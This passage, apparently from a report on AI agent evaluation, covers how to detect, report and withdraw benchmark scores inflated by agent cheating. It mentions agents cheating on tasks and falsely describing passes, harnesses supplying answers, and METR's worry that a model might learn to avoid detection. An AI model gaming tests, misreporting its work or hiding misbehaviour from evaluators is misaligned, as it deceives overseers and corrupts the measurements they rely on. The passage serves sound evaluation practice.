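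A rerun also needs an allowance for chance, like the College Board's 90-point margin. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which scores based on a single run per task varied by up to six percentage points. A two-point drop after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the loophole had raised the score.

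### Withdrawing and publishing scores

When ETS cancels a score it has already reported, it notifies the institutions that received the score. The maintainers of a public leaderboard don't know who has read or quoted a score, so they should leave the withdrawn entry visible and explain what was wrong with it. The College Board generally keeps its reasons for cancelling a score confidential to protect the student's privacy, but that concern doesn't apply to a model.

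Withdrawing a submission is the right response when cheating affects all of it, as with the Terminal-Bench 2 entries whose harnesses supplied answers. If an agent cheated on only a few tasks, a corrected score is more useful than no score. Removing every entry with any cheating would also discourage developers from publishing transcripts, because outsiders can usually catch cheating only when transcripts are public.

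A report should give the numbers of clean passes, clean failures, cheated passes and cheated failures, so that readers can apply whichever treatment suits their purpose. For the 100-task example, a short summary would be "50% solved without detected cheating; cheating detected in 25% of runs; honest ability between 50% and 75% if no cheating was missed". The report should also include:

- the definition of cheating and the exact prompt;
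- the harness, the software versions and what the agent could reach on the network, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends;
- how the evaluator looked for cheating, and how often that method misses cases or raises false alarms;
- which runs the evaluator repeated, and why;
- who could edit the report or block its publication.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* also recommends stating whether each failure was the fault of the task or its environment, the recorded evidence, the grader or the agent. This takes more work, but it would stop readers from blaming a model for a broken test.

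*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* uses saved transcripts, grading code and repeated runs to check recorded benchmark scores. These checks can catch passes that the benchmark's own grader doesn't reproduce and passes that the agent earned but described falsely.

A developer that searches thoroughly for cheating and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searched. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared Sol's misbehaviour. It said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.
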